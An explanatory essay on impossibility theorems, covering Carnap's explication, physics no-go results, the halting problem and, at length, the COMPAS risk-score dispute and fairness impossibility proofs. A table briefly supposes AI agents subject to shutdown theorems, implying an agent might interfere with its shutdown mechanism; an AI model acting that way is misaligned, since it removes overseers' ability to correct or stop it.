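# Impossibility theorems in fairness and AI alignment: real tensions or artifacts of formalization

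## What an impossibility theorem proves and what it leaves open

An impossibility theorem proves that certain formal conditions cannot all hold together, except perhaps in trivial cases. In the nineteenth century, for example, mathematicians proved that no straightedge-and-compass method can trisect every angle. Three such results bear on how people judge and design AI systems: the conflict between calibration and equal error rates in risk scores (numbers courts use to estimate how likely someone is to reoffend), the shutdown theorems about artificial agents, and Kenneth Arrow's theorem on merging many people's preferences into one ranking.

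A valid impossibility proof shows that a set of conditions contradict one another. It does not show whether fairness or safe shutdown is itself contradictory, because the conditions are someone's attempt to formalize the concept. The conflict is a real tension if it remains under every acceptable formalization, and an artifact if it disappears when someone changes a formal choice that the concept does not require. The proof looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires examining how the conditions relate to the concept and what happened to earlier theorems when people challenged their conditions.

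### From a concept to a formula

People called things fair or unfair long before anyone defined fairness mathematically. A formalization is a mathematical statement meant to capture a concept or part of it, such as "the false positive rate is the same in every group" for fairness. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave the classic account of moving from a concept to a formalization, which he called explication. In 1950 he described the task as "transforming a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

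The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* lists the four standards by which Carnap judged a proposed replacement for a concept: exactness, similarity to the old concept, fruitfulness for theory and, after those, simplicity. The replacement need not match the old concept exactly. When biologists stopped counting whales as fish, they departed from ordinary usage on a clear case, and Carnap accepted this because the narrower concept was more useful in biology. On his view, a concept also has no single correct replacement. Several formalizations can coexist for different purposes, so a theorem about one applies to another only if somebody shows that it does.

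Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that replacing a concept changes the subject and leaves the original problem unsolved. Critics of fairness research make a related complaint about a "formalism trap". Carnap replied that many philosophical problems arise from vague language and rightly disappear with it. Who is right seems to depend on the case. One case that supports Carnap has the form of a small impossibility theorem.

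It concerns confirmation, the relation between evidence and a hypothesis that the evidence supports. Three principles sound like truisms.

- (a) A statement confirms itself.
- (b) Evidence that confirms a claim also confirms a stronger claim that entails it, as a correct prediction of the tides supports the theory of gravity behind it.
- (c) Evidence that confirms a claim also confirms whatever follows from that claim.

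For any two statements E and H, E confirms E by (a). The conjunction "E and H" entails E, so E confirms "E and H" by (b). That conjunction also entails H, so E confirms H by (c). Every statement therefore confirms every other, and the fact that grass is green is evidence that the moon is made of cheese. Carl Hempel noticed this result in 1945.

Carnap argued that "confirms" covers two concepts. Evidence can make a hypothesis probable, meaning that the probability of H given E exceeds some threshold, or it can make a hypothesis more probable than it was before. Suppose we roll a fair die, and let E be "the roll is even" and H be "the roll is odd or a six". Learning E raises the probability of "E and H" (a six) from 1/6 to 1/3, but it lowers the probability of H from 2/3 to 1/3. So if confirming means raising the probability, (c) fails. If it means making the probability exceed one half, (c)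 holds but (b) fails, because E makes "even" certain, while "six", which entails "even", has a probability of only 1/3. The proof fails under both readings. The conflict was an artifact of using one word for two concepts, and fixing it required almost no change because both concepts were already in use.

### Conditions, domains and trivial cases

An impossibility theorem shows that no member of a class D, such as the class of all risk scores or all voting rules, satisfies all of the conditions C₁, …, Cₙ. Equivalently, any member of D that satisfies n − 1 of the conditions violates the remaining one. The conditions play the same logical role, so the theorem gives no reason to drop one rather than another.

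D deserves as much attention as the conditions do. The trisection proof covers constructions with compass and unmarked straightedge. Lipton (2013) pointed out in the post *No-Go Theorems* that a single distance mark on the ruler makes trisection possible, and that some angles, such as 90 degrees, can be trisected without one. A proof that no method works for every angle is compatible with methods that work for many.

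The conditions in an impossibility theorem can often all hold together, but only in a narrow class of cases that mathematicians call trivial. For example, a host who can cook only one dish can serve every guest their favourite if they all have the same favourite. "Trivial" here doesn't mean unimportant. The theorem hardly matters in practice if such cases are the norm, and it matters more the rarer they are.

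### Preference orderings and expected utility

Theorems on agents and on voting repeatedly use two formalizations of wanting something. One is a preference ordering, which ranks options. Suppose Ana prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water. Her ranking is complete if, for any two of the drinks, she either prefers one or finds them equally good. It is transitive if these preferences imply that she also prefers tea to water. If she preferred water to tea instead, her preferences would form a cycle, and whichever drink she held, she would rather have another.

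Completeness is the more questionable of the two requirements. Someone choosing between a career in law and one in music may find neither better. If they are indifferent, a slightly higher salary in law should decide the choice. If the raise changes nothing, they do not regard the careers as equal, and their ranking is better described as incomplete.

An expected-utility agent picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average of a numerical value, its utility. For example, a delivery robot might choose between delivering one parcel for certain and trying a shortcut with a 60 percent chance of delivering two and a 40 percent chance of delivering none. If utility equals the number of parcels, the shortcut has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2, compared with 1 for the certain delivery, so the robot takes the shortcut. If a second parcel adds only half as much value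 as the first, two parcels are worth 1.5, the shortcut's expected utility is 0.9, and the robot delivers the single parcel. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that any agent with complete and transitive preferences over such gambles, plus two further conditions on how it treats probabilities, chooses as if it maximized expected utility. The utility numbers are therefore a convenient way to represent the agent's preferences, and the substantive claims about the agent are the conditions on those preferences.

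### Five things one can deny

Dardashti's *No-Go Theorems* (2021), a philosophy paper that shares Lipton's title, divides physicists' no-go theorems into five elements. The goal G is what the theorem appears to forbid. Mathematical structures M represent the physical assumptions P, and the derivation takes place in a framework F, which may be pure mathematics, a particular theory or a model. The background assumptions B are well-supported claims that play no part in the derivation. A no-go result exists when a consequence of P, represented by M within F, contradicts G or B. Because the five elements together produce a contradiction, one may in principle deny any of them.

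Dardashti's examples all come from physics. Carried over to fairness and alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend), the denials come out roughly like this:

| What one denies | Risk scores and fairness | AI agents and alignment |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | Stop looking for a score that meets every condition on the list | Accept an agent that lacks one of the wanted properties, or leave it unbuilt |
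| An assumption of substance | Argue that fairness never required one of the conditions | Argue that a competent agent need not behave as one condition prescribes |
| The mathematical structure | Keep the requirement but write it differently, for instance by changing which people an error rate counts | Represent the agent's wants by a ranking with gaps |
| The framework | Judge the whole decision process and what it does to people, where the theorem looked at the score alone | Model the agent together with its overseers, where the theorem looked at one agent choosing alone |
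| A background assumption | Change the facts behind the conflict, such as unequal reoffending rates | Keep the shutdown mechanism out of the agent's reach |

The boundaries blur, as Dardashti concedes for physics, and they blur more in ethics, where a condition like "equal error rates" is both a moral demand and a piece of notation. Physicists can also test some of their assumptions by experiment, but no experiment shows whether fairness requires calibration. In ethics, agreement about particular cases serves as the data.

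Dardashti is most persuasive on the elements of a no-go theorem that readers neglect. Readers usually either abandon the goal or attack a physical assumption, and they seldom examine the mathematical structure, which has the weakest support. Evidence can show that a structure is too poor to describe something, but not that every richer structure would also fail. He therefore recommends treating a new no-go theorem first as a guide to ways forward. *Haag as a How-To Theorem* (2023) makes a similar case about a theorem that seems to leave quantum field theory with no way to model interactions, arguing that the theorem is valuable partly because it guides modellers to other methods.

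The goal also needs to be stated exactly. Bell's theorem shows that no theory with only local causes reproduces all the correlations that quantum mechanics predicts. Cuffaro (2015), in *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective*, argued that such no-go results do not settle whether engineers can build a classical system that reproduces the same statistics. The parts of a computer can exchange signals, so it can produce correlations that separated particles with only local causes cannot.

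### A theorem that gave way: Coleman and Mandula

In physics, a symmetry is a change that leaves the laws of nature the same. Some symmetries act on space and time, such as shifting an experiment sideways or setting it in uniform motion. Together these form the Poincaré group. Others, called internal symmetries, exchange one kind of particle for another. Werner Heisenberg introduced one in 1932 that swaps protons and neutrons, which the strong nuclear force affects in the same way.

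In the 1960s physicists wanted to combine the two sorts of symmetry. One reason was that protons and neutrons differ slightly in mass. If the internal symmetry operation commutes with translations in spacetime (the order in which they are applied makes no difference), the two particles must have equal mass. If the operations failed to commute in a suitable way, the masses would differ by the observed amount. Another reason was unification. An internal symmetry had already sorted many new particles into families of equal spin, and a larger one, SU(6), joined families of different spin. SU(6) worked as an approximation at low speeds, but nobody could make it consistent with relativity.

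William McGlinn showed in 1964 that, under strong assumptions, the two kinds of symmetry combine only trivially, with neither affecting the other. Lochlainn O'Raifeartaigh relaxed the assumptions in 1965. In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula reached the same conclusion for the symmetries of the S-matrix, the table of probability amplitudes for the outcomes of particle collisions. They assumed that the symmetries include the Poincaré group, that only finitely many particle types lie below any given mass, that particles scatter at almost all energies, and that the amplitudes vary smoothly in a precise sense. They also assumed a fifth condition, which they described as "both technical and ugly".

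West's *Introduction to Rigid Supersymmetric Theories* explains why the theorem holds. When two particles collide, conservation of momentum and angular momentum leaves only the scattering angle undetermined. Another symmetry tied to spacetime would add a conservation law that restricted the particles to a few isolated angles. An amplitude that varies smoothly with the angle and is zero at all but a few isolated angles must be zero everywhere, so the particles would pass through each other without interacting.

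According to Dardashti, this was the final blow to the programme. Yet between 1971 and 1974, Golfand and Likhtman in Moscow, Volkov and Akulov in Kharkov, and Wess and Zumino found theories that combine the two kinds of symmetry non-trivially. None of the three groups was trying to get round the theorem, and their first papers did not cite it. Coleman and Mandula had assumed, without listing it as an assumption, that symmetries form a Lie algebra, a structure whose elements combine through the commutator AB − BA. The new theories also had elements that combine through the anticommutator AB + BA, in a structure that mathematicians had introduced in the 1950s. In these theories, now called supersymmetric, combining two of the new operations yields a shift in spacetime, which is the kind of mixing the theorem seemed to forbid.

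*Lie subalgebras of the Weyl algebra* calls the restriction "absolutely natural at that moment, in 1967". *Flavour and Higgs physics near the Fermi scale* (2013) notes that, unlike causality or locality, it had no particular physical reason behind it. Both seem correct. Such assumptions are dangerous because they are natural enough to go unnoticed, so nobody defends them even when there is no good reason for them.

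The ordinary part of a supersymmetric theory still obeys the theorem, as West notes. In 1975 Rudolf Haag, Jan Łopuszański and Martin Sohnius proved that, within the richer structure, supersymmetry is the only extension of the spacetime symmetries. In *Novel possible symmetries of S-matrix generated by $\mathbb{Z}_2^n$-graded Lie superalgebras*, Ito and Nago (2025) studied a family of structures in which Lie algebras are the case n = 0 and the supersymmetric ones the case n = 1, and found that larger n admits further new symmetries. Each generalization has allowed more symmetries but still ruled some out.

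### A theorem still in dispute: von Neumann's

Quantum mechanics gives only probabilities for most measurements. A hidden-variables theory would add facts about a system that determine each result in advance. In a 1932 book, von Neumann published a proof that no such theory is possible, and many physicists considered the question settled for thirty years.

The problem is a premise about averages. For ordinary quantum states, the average of a sum of two quantities is the sum of their averages. Von Neumann required the same of the hypothetical states in which hidden variables fix every value. In such a state, each average is just the fixed value, so the values themselves must add in the same way. Consider a particle whose spin along x and along y can each come out as +1 or −1. Quantum mechanics allows the sum of the two quantities only the values +√2 and −√2, but two numbers that are each +1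 or −1 add up to −2, 0 or 2. The premise therefore leads to a contradiction, but there is little reason to accept it for these states. Nobody can measure the two spins together, and measuring their sum takes a separate experiment with the apparatus turned to a diagonal direction.

The mathematician and philosopher Grete Hermann objected to the premise in 1935, but physicists ignored her, as *John Bell and the Nature of the Quantum World* (2014) recounts. In 1952 David Bohm published a working hidden-variables theory, which the proof had supposedly ruled out. In 1966 John Bell independently made the same objection as Hermann and constructed a hidden-variables model of a single spin. David Mermin, in *Hidden Variables and the Two Theorems of John Bell* (2018), a reissue of his 1993 paper, called the premise "silly".

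Bub (2010), in *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof*, argued that Bell had misread von Neumann's claim. Dieks, in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof* (2018), pointed out that von Neumann had defined the sum of two quantities that cannot be measured together as the quantity whose average is the sum of their averages, so additivity holds by definition. On that reading the theorem is sound but rules out only theories that keep the quantum way of adding quantities, and Bohm's does not. Mermin and Rüdiger Schack replied in *Homer nodded* (2018) that von Neumann had made a real blunder, and *Hidden Variables* (2024) defended him again. The dispute is over what the premise means and whether a hidden-variables theory has to respect it. Reading the theorem more narrowly makes it easier to defend, but it then rules out fewer theories.

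Physicists did not conclude from von Neumann's case that no-go theorems are worthless, and later theorems improved on his by assuming less. One form of the result that Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker proved in the 1960s uses 18 directions in a four-dimensional space, arranged in nine sets of four perpendicular directions, with each direction in exactly two sets. Certain hidden-variables theories would have to assign 1 to exactly one direction in each set and 0 to the rest. This is impossible, because the nine sets need nine 1s in total, but each direction assigned 1 is counted twice, which makes the total even. The theorem does not rule out Bohm's theory, as Lipton notes, but it does rule out a wide class of others. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) describes two decades of such results as a way of investigating the limits of physical theories.

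### A theorem that has held: the halting problem

Dardashti also argues from history that people will probably find ways around current impossibility theorems, as they did with von Neumann's theorem, Coleman and Mandula's, and others. But this sample includes only theorems that people got around, and omits results such as the undecidability of the halting problem, which nobody has.

No program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program would eventually stop on that input or run forever. Suppose a program H could. Then we could write another program, D, that takes a program's text and uses H to find out whether that program halts on its own text. D then runs forever if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "runs forever". If D stops when run on its own text, H must have output "runs forever", and if D never stops, H must have output "halts". H is wrong in both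 cases, so it cannot exist. Alan Turing published the essentials of this argument in 1936.

A different algebra helped the physicists, but a different formalization of "program" does not remove the halting problem. Logicians in the 1930s had several formalizations, including Turing's machines, Alonzo Church's lambda calculus, and the recursive functions of Kurt Gödel and Stephen Kleene. These look nothing alike, but by 1937 Church, Kleene and Turing had proved that they compute exactly the same functions. Every general-purpose programming language since computes those functions too. The proof that the halting problem is unsolvable requires only that programs can take programs as input and that one can wrap a program in a few extra instructions, and any plausible account of computation allows both. Turing even considered machines with an "oracle" that solves the halting problem for ordinary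 machines, but those machines have a halting problem of their own, which they cannot solve.

The claim that these definitions capture the informal idea of computation is a thesis, not a theorem, because the idea itself is informal. The support for it is that people who formalized the concept independently, in different ways, arrived at equivalent definitions. Attempts to formalize fairness have not converged in this way.

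There are ways around the theorem, but each has a clear limitation. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so if it runs for more than 2ⁿ steps it has repeated one and will loop forever. This solves the halting problem for real computers in principle, but takes too long to be useful. One can also use a language in which every program stops, but such a language can't express some computable functions, including its own interpreter. Or one can settle for a checker that sometimes returns "unknown", as programmers do every day. Every checker must fail on infinitely many inputs, though, because a programmer could correct a finite number of failures with a lookup table and would then have H, the program the theorem rules out.

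### Five tests

Comparing these histories suggests five tests, though none of the works above proposes this list. A single good alternative formalization can show that a conflict is an artifact. But nobody can check every acceptable formalization, so the verdict "real tension" always rests on failed attempts to find one that avoids the conflict.

1. Does a clear case of the concept violate a condition? Bohm's theory plainly has hidden variables and breaks von Neumann's premise, which is strong evidence that the premise is no part of the idea. The counterpart for fairness would be a procedure that nearly everyone accepts as fair and that breaks one of the conditions. The test needs agreement about the case, and a defender can always reply, as Bub and Dieks in effect do, that the theorem was about something narrower.

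2. Does the conflict survive weaker conditions? An assumption often splits into parts, and denying one part gives up less than denying the whole. Surviving this test is good evidence but can mislead. The conflict between the symmetries outlived two rounds of weakening from McGlinn to Coleman and Mandula, and all three proofs relied on Lie algebras. Weakening only the listed conditions leaves the unlisted ones where they were.

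3. Does the conflict return in a different framework? The halting problem returned in every account of computation and even with oracles added. The symmetry conflict returned in a milder form. Hempel's collapse did not return at all once confirmation had a probabilistic definition.

4. Is near-satisfaction impossible too, or only exact satisfaction? Nobody can trisect a 60-degree angle exactly with straightedge and compass. But bisecting angles gives a quarter, then a quarter of that, and so on, and 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3. After five terms the error is about a fiftieth of a degree. That theorem is absolute as mathematics and no obstacle to a carpenter. With a theorem about risk scores or agents, one has to ask how far each condition must bend before the others fit, and most statements of such theorems leave this out.

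5. What does each way out cost, judged by the concept itself? Carnap's standard of similarity is the natural measure here: how much of what people used the concept for does the change throw away? Giving up the rule that symmetries combine only through commutators took nothing from the idea of a symmetry. A language in which every program halts gives up part of what people meant by computing. Convenience is a separate matter. A way out can be expensive to build and cost the concept nothing, or be as easy as deleting a condition and abandon the thing that made anyone care.

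## Why a risk score cannot be calibrated and have equal error rates

The conflict over risk scores became public in May 2016, when the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS. Courts in several US states used this program, sold by the company Northpointe, to estimate how likely a defendant was to reoffend. Defendants answer its 137 questions themselves, or officials answer them from criminal records. None is about race. COMPAS then gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 counts as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

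### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica's *Machine Bias* opened with two arrests in Broward County, Florida. An 18-year-old Black woman who had grabbed a child's bicycle and scooter received a risk score of 8. A 41-year-old white man who had shoplifted tools and had already served five years for armed robbery received a 3. Two years later, she had no new charges, and he was serving an eight-year sentence for breaking into a warehouse.

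To find out whether such mistakes followed a pattern, the reporters obtained the scores of people arrested in the county in 2013 and 2014 and searched public records for new arrests over the next two years. They treated a new arrest as reoffending, and they counted medium and high scores together as "higher risk". ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts:

| | Black, low risk | Black, higher risk | White, low risk | White, higher risk |
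|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new arrest | 990 | 805 | 1,139 | 349 |
| New arrest | 532 | 1,369 | 461 | 505 |

Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 44.9 percent of the Black defendants higher risk, compared with 23.5 percent of the white ones. Among those with a new arrest, it had rated 28.0 percent of the Black defendants low risk, compared with 47.7 percent of the white ones. ProPublica concluded that the software was biased against Black people.

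Northpointe, which later renamed itself equivant, replied that ProPublica had chosen the wrong statistics. equivant's *Response to ProPublica* maintains that the scale is equally accurate for Black and white defendants. Northpointe looked at people with the same rating and asked how many of them reoffended. By that measure, ProPublica's own counts support the company. Among defendants rated higher risk, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants were arrested again.

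In their September 2016 reanalysis, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also concluded that a given score meant "roughly the same likelihood of recidivism" for white and Black defendants. In the low category, 29 percent of white and 35 percent of Black defendants were arrested again, compared with 53 and 56 percent in the medium category and 73 and 75 percent in the high category. Once their model included a defendant's score, age and gender, adding race did not significantly improve the prediction.

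They also objected that ProPublica had merged three risk categories into two, so they recalculated the error rates with medium risk counted as low. The rates changed, but the gap remained. COMPAS now wrongly rated 14 percent of Black and 5 percent of white non-reoffenders high risk, and it missed 62 percent of Black and 80 percent of white reoffenders.

Both sides described the same data correctly, and an error in that data did not settle their dispute. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that a mistake in how ProPublica built its dataset raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The mistake distorted the figures Northpointe's side relied on but barely changed ProPublica's, because Northpointe's side compared reoffending rates among people with similar scores, while ProPublica compared scores among people with the same outcome.

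### Reading the table by rows and by columns

ProPublica calculated its error rates from the rows of the table. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the tool flags as higher risk. For Black defendants, it is 805 / (990 + 805), or 44.9 percent. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool fails to flag. For Black defendants, it is 532 / (532 + 1,369), or 28.0 percent.

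Northpointe calculated its figures within each column. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the outcome. For Black defendants it is 1,369 out of 805 + 1,369, or 63 percent.

Calibration is also checked within columns, but it covers every score and requires the score to be a correct probability. In each group, 30 percent of the people who receive a score of 0.3 must have the outcome. Stewart (2022), in *Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment*, compares this with weather forecasting, where a calibrated forecaster sees rain on 10 percent of the days for which she forecast a 10 percent chance. He distinguishes calibration from a weaker condition, which requires only that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in every group, whatever that rate is. If half the people with a score of 0.8 reoffend in both groups, the weaker condition holds,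 but the score overstates the risk in both.

In ProPublica's sample, 31 percent of defendants rated low risk and 61 percent of those rated higher risk were arrested again. If we replace the two labels with these probabilities, the score is roughly calibrated. Among defendants assigned 31 percent, 35 percent of Black defendants and 29 percent of white defendants were arrested again. Among those assigned 61 percent, the rates were 63 percent for Black defendants and 59 percent for white defendants.

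Now suppose a clerk accidentally enters every reoffender twice. The shares within each row stay the same, so neither error rate changes. But reoffenders now make up a larger share of each column, so the PPV rises. ProPublica's data error had much the same effect.

The base rate, the share of a group that reoffends, was 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants in this sample. If a tool has the same error rates in both groups, its flags will be right more often in the group with the higher base rate. For the flags to be right equally often in both groups, the error rates have to differ.

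### The theorem and its proof

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, turned this observation into a theorem about scores of every kind. They considered any method that sorts people by what it knows about them and assigns each a score between 0 and 1. They imposed three conditions:

- (A) The score is calibrated within each group.
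- (B) People without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- (C) People with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

Conditions (B) and (C) extend the idea of equal error rates to scores. If the only scores were 0 and 1, the average in (B) would be the false positive rate, and the average in (C) would be one minus the false negative rate.

According to the theorem, a method can meet all three conditions only if the two groups have equal base rates or the method predicts perfectly.

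Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, p. Suppose that 200 people in the group have a score of 0.3. Their scores add up to 60, and by calibration 60 of them reoffend. The same equality holds at every score, so the sum of all the group's scores equals its total number of reoffenders. Dividing both totals by the size of the group shows that the average score equals p.

Under conditions (B) and (C), non-reoffenders have the same average score x in both groups, and reoffenders have the same average score y. In a group with base rate p, a share p reoffends and a share 1 − p does not, so the group's average score is (1 − p)x + py = x + (y − x)p, which is linear in p.

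Combining the two results gives p = x + (y − x)p for each group. Both sides are straight lines in p. If the base rates differ, the lines meet at two points, so they must be the same line, which means x = 0 and y = 1. Since no score lies below 0 or above 1, every non-reoffender must score exactly 0 and every reoffender exactly 1, which is perfect prediction.

Suppose that in both groups non-reoffenders have an average risk score of 0.3 and reoffenders 0.7. In a group with a base rate of 50 percent, the overall average is 0.5, as calibration requires. In a group with a base rate of 40 percent, it is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.46 when it should be 0.40, so the scores overstate that group's risk. Lowering that group's scores until they are calibrated would make its non-reoffenders, its reoffenders or both average less than their counterparts in the other group.

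Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that the method has the exact reoffending rate for every combination of recorded characteristics. Real methods have to estimate these rates, so they face the same limits plus estimation error. Better statistics therefore cannot remove the conflict unless they make the prediction perfect.

### Chouldechova's identity

Courts often act on a label such as "high risk" and not on the number behind it. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how the conflict arises for labels, using an identity that links the error rates, the PPV and the base rate p:

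FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. The factor p/(1 − p) is the number of reoffenders divided by the number of non-reoffenders, (1 − PPV)/PPV is the number of wrong flags divided by the number of right ones, and 1 − FNR is the number of right flags divided by the number of reoffenders. Multiplying the factors cancels the reoffenders and the right flags, leaving the number of wrong flags divided by the number of non-reoffenders, which is the false positive rate. The identity therefore holds for any tool that flags at least one person correctly.

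Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50 and 40 percent, and that the PPV is 60 percent and the false negative rate 40 percent in both.

| | Group with 50% base rate | Group with 40% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 400 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags | 300 | 240 |
| Everyone the tool flags | 500 | 400 |
| Non-reoffenders the tool flags | 200 | 160 |
| Non-reoffenders | 500 | 600 |
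| False positive rate | 40% | about 27% |

The identity gives the same results: 1 × 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.40 and 2/3 × 2/3 × 0.6 ≈ 0.27. An innocent member of the 50 percent group is 1.5 times as likely to be flagged as an innocent member of the other group, which is the ratio of the groups' odds of reoffending, 1 and 2/3.

Changing the tool to remove one inequality creates another. To lower the false positive rate of the 50 percent group to 27 percent while keeping the PPV at 60 percent, the tool would have to miss 60 percent of that group's reoffenders, compared with 40 percent in the other group. If both groups had a false positive rate of 27 percent and a false negative rate of 40 percent, the PPV would be 69 percent in the 50 percent group and 60 percent in the other.

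In this example, flagged people reoffend at the same rate in both groups, but 40 percent of unflagged people reoffend in one group and about 27 percent in the other. Calibration requires the rates for unflagged people to match too. Suppose that 60 percent of flagged people and 30 percent of unflagged people reoffend in each group. Since the base rates are 50 and 40 percent, the tool must flag two thirds of the first group and one third of the second. The false positive rates are then 53 and 22 percent, and the false negative rates 20 and 50 percent. ProPublica found much the same pattern in Broward County, where the false positive rates were 45 and 23 percent and the false negative rates 28 and 48 percent.

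The identity also shows how much of the gap in Broward County came from base rates. The false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.9 times the rate for white defendants. Their odds of a new arrest were 1.6 times as high, so the ratio of false positive rates would still have been 1.6 if both groups had the same PPV and false negative rate. The rest of the gap came from the lower false negative rate for Black defendants, partly offset by their slightly higher PPV. Chouldechova found that error rates differed at every cutoff on the ten-point scale. She also calculated that lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to that of white defendants, at the white defendants' PPV, would have meant missing around 70 percent of Black reoffenders.

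These gaps can affect punishment. Suppose a court adds a year to the sentence of everyone rated higher risk. By a formula of Chouldechova's, the average sentences of non-reoffenders in the two groups then differ by one year times the difference between the groups' false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more, on average, than white defendants who would not.

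All of these figures count arrests, and many offenders are never caught. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics that police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes. If police catch offenders in one group more often than in another, the gap between the groups' arrest rates may be larger or smaller than the gap between their offending rates. The theorem holds whichever outcome the table records, but a tool calibrated for arrests may not be calibrated for crimes.

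### The two exceptions

When base rates are equal, all three conditions can hold. Giving everyone the base rate as their score is calibrated and treats the groups identically, but it does not distinguish between people. More informative scores can also meet the conditions, because the two lines in the proof coincide and many values of x and y satisfy both equations. For example, if the base rate is 50 percent in both groups, average scores of 0.3 for non-reoffenders and 0.7 for reoffenders are compatible with calibration.

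Perfect prediction requires that the recorded facts about a person determine whether they will reoffend. COMPAS was far from perfect. Flores and colleagues found that when one defendant with a new arrest and one without were chosen at random, the one with the new arrest had the higher score about 71 percent of the time. A coin flip would achieve 50 percent and a perfect predictor 100 percent. Since the base rates were also unequal, at 51 and 39 percent, neither exception applied in Broward County.

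Labels allow one further exception if we require only equal PPVs. Suppose a tool flags 300 of the 500 reoffenders in one group and 240 of the 400 in the other, and nobody else. Its PPV is 100 percent, its false positive rate is zero and its false negative rate is 40 percent in both groups. It still isn't calibrated, because 29 percent of the unflagged people reoffend in one group and 21 percent in the other. Such a tool is hardly more realistic than a perfect predictor, because it never wrongly flags anyone.

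### Why the theorem also applies to judges

The proof and the identity hold however the scores or labels were produced. Suppose a judge decides by instinct whom to detain before trial, detaining the people she expects to reoffend. Her decisions can go into the same table, with detention in place of the "higher risk" label. If the base rates differ and she makes both kinds of mistake, she cannot have equal error rates in both groups while her decisions to detain and to release are also equally reliable in both.

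Miconi (2017), in *The impossibility of “fairness”*, proved a version of the result that covers any predictor, human or algorithmic, and added another measure, the number of people flagged for every person who reoffends. By this measure COMPAS was harsher on Black defendants. It flagged 2,174 of them when 1,901 had a new arrest, and 854 white defendants when 966 had one. Miconi showed that if base rates differ and the predictor makes both kinds of error, equality on any one of three measures (the error rates, the reliability of both labels, or the number flagged per reoffender) rules out full equality on either of the other two.

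His paper is a proof with no data on judges, so it does not show how large the gaps in their decisions are. Those gaps are also harder to measure, because when a judge keeps someone in jail, usually no one can find out whether that person would have reoffended. Replacing the software with a judge would therefore leave the conflict in place and make it harder to see.

Miconi also warned against using the theorem to excuse real discrimination. Some inequality is unavoidable when base rates differ, but a judge or a tool can easily add more. Suppose the tool in the worked example flagged 100 more non-reoffenders in the 50 percent group. These extra errors, which the theorem does not require, would raise that group's false positive rate from 40 to 60 percent and lower its PPV from 60 to 50 percent.

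## Whether both conditions are requirements of fairness

The theorem is a problem only for someone who thinks fairness requires both calibration and equal error rates. Philosophers have offered counterexamples to each condition, describing plainly fair predictors that violate it.

### People, coins and rooms

The best-known counterexample is in Hedden (2021), *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*. A random process gives each person a coin and assigns them to room A or room B. The coins have different biases, and each coin's label gives its true chance of landing heads. The task is to predict who will get heads when each person tosses their coin once. Hedden's predictor uses the number on the label as the person's risk score, and predicts heads if it is above 0.5 and tails if it is below.

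His argument has three premises:

1. If a perfectly fair predictor can violate a criterion, fairness does not require that criterion.
2. The label reader is perfectly fair. It ignores the rooms, the label is the relevant fact and not a stand-in for the room, and no other method can be expected to predict as well.
3. The label reader can violate ten of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden collected from the literature, all at once, even when both rooms have the same base rate.

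So fairness requires none of the ten. The eleventh is calibration, which the label reader always satisfies, because a coin labeled 0.6 has a 60 percent chance of landing heads.

Hedden supported the third premise with an example in which the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply. The last ten rows of the table cover the ten criteria, each of which requires the same figure for both rooms.

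| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the higher label | 12 at 0.75, of whom 9 get heads | 10 at 0.6, of whom 6 get heads |
| People with the lower label | 8 at 0.125, of whom 1 gets heads | 10 at 0.4, of whom 4 get heads |
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
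| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Share of "tails" predictions that are right | 87.5% | 60% |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Share of people for whom it predicts heads | 60% | 50% |
| "Heads" predictions per person who gets heads | 1.2 | 1 |

For example, of the ten people in room A who get heads, nine have a score of 0.75 and one has 0.125, so their average score is (9 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.125) / 10 = 0.6875. The average for those who get heads in room B is (6 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.4) / 10 = 0.52. The predictor wrongly forecast heads for three of the ten people in room A who get tails, a false positive rate of 30 percent. In room B the rate is four out of ten, or 40 percent.

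Hedden's rooms have equal base rates, so the theorem does not apply to them, and a predictor that gave everyone a score of 0.5 would meet every condition. But that predictor would ignore the information on the labels.

Most objections concern the second premise. One is that a prediction nobody acts on can't be unfair to anyone, so the example is fair for an uninteresting reason. Hedden answered that anyone who says this has accepted his point about predictions, and that we could attach prizes and penalties to the predictions without making the label reader unfair to either room. Another objection is that rooms are unlike races, because nobody has oppressed the people of room B and being in room B doesn't affect how a coin lands. Hedden agreed, but he claimed only that the criteria are not necessary for fairness, and one counterexample is enough to show that.

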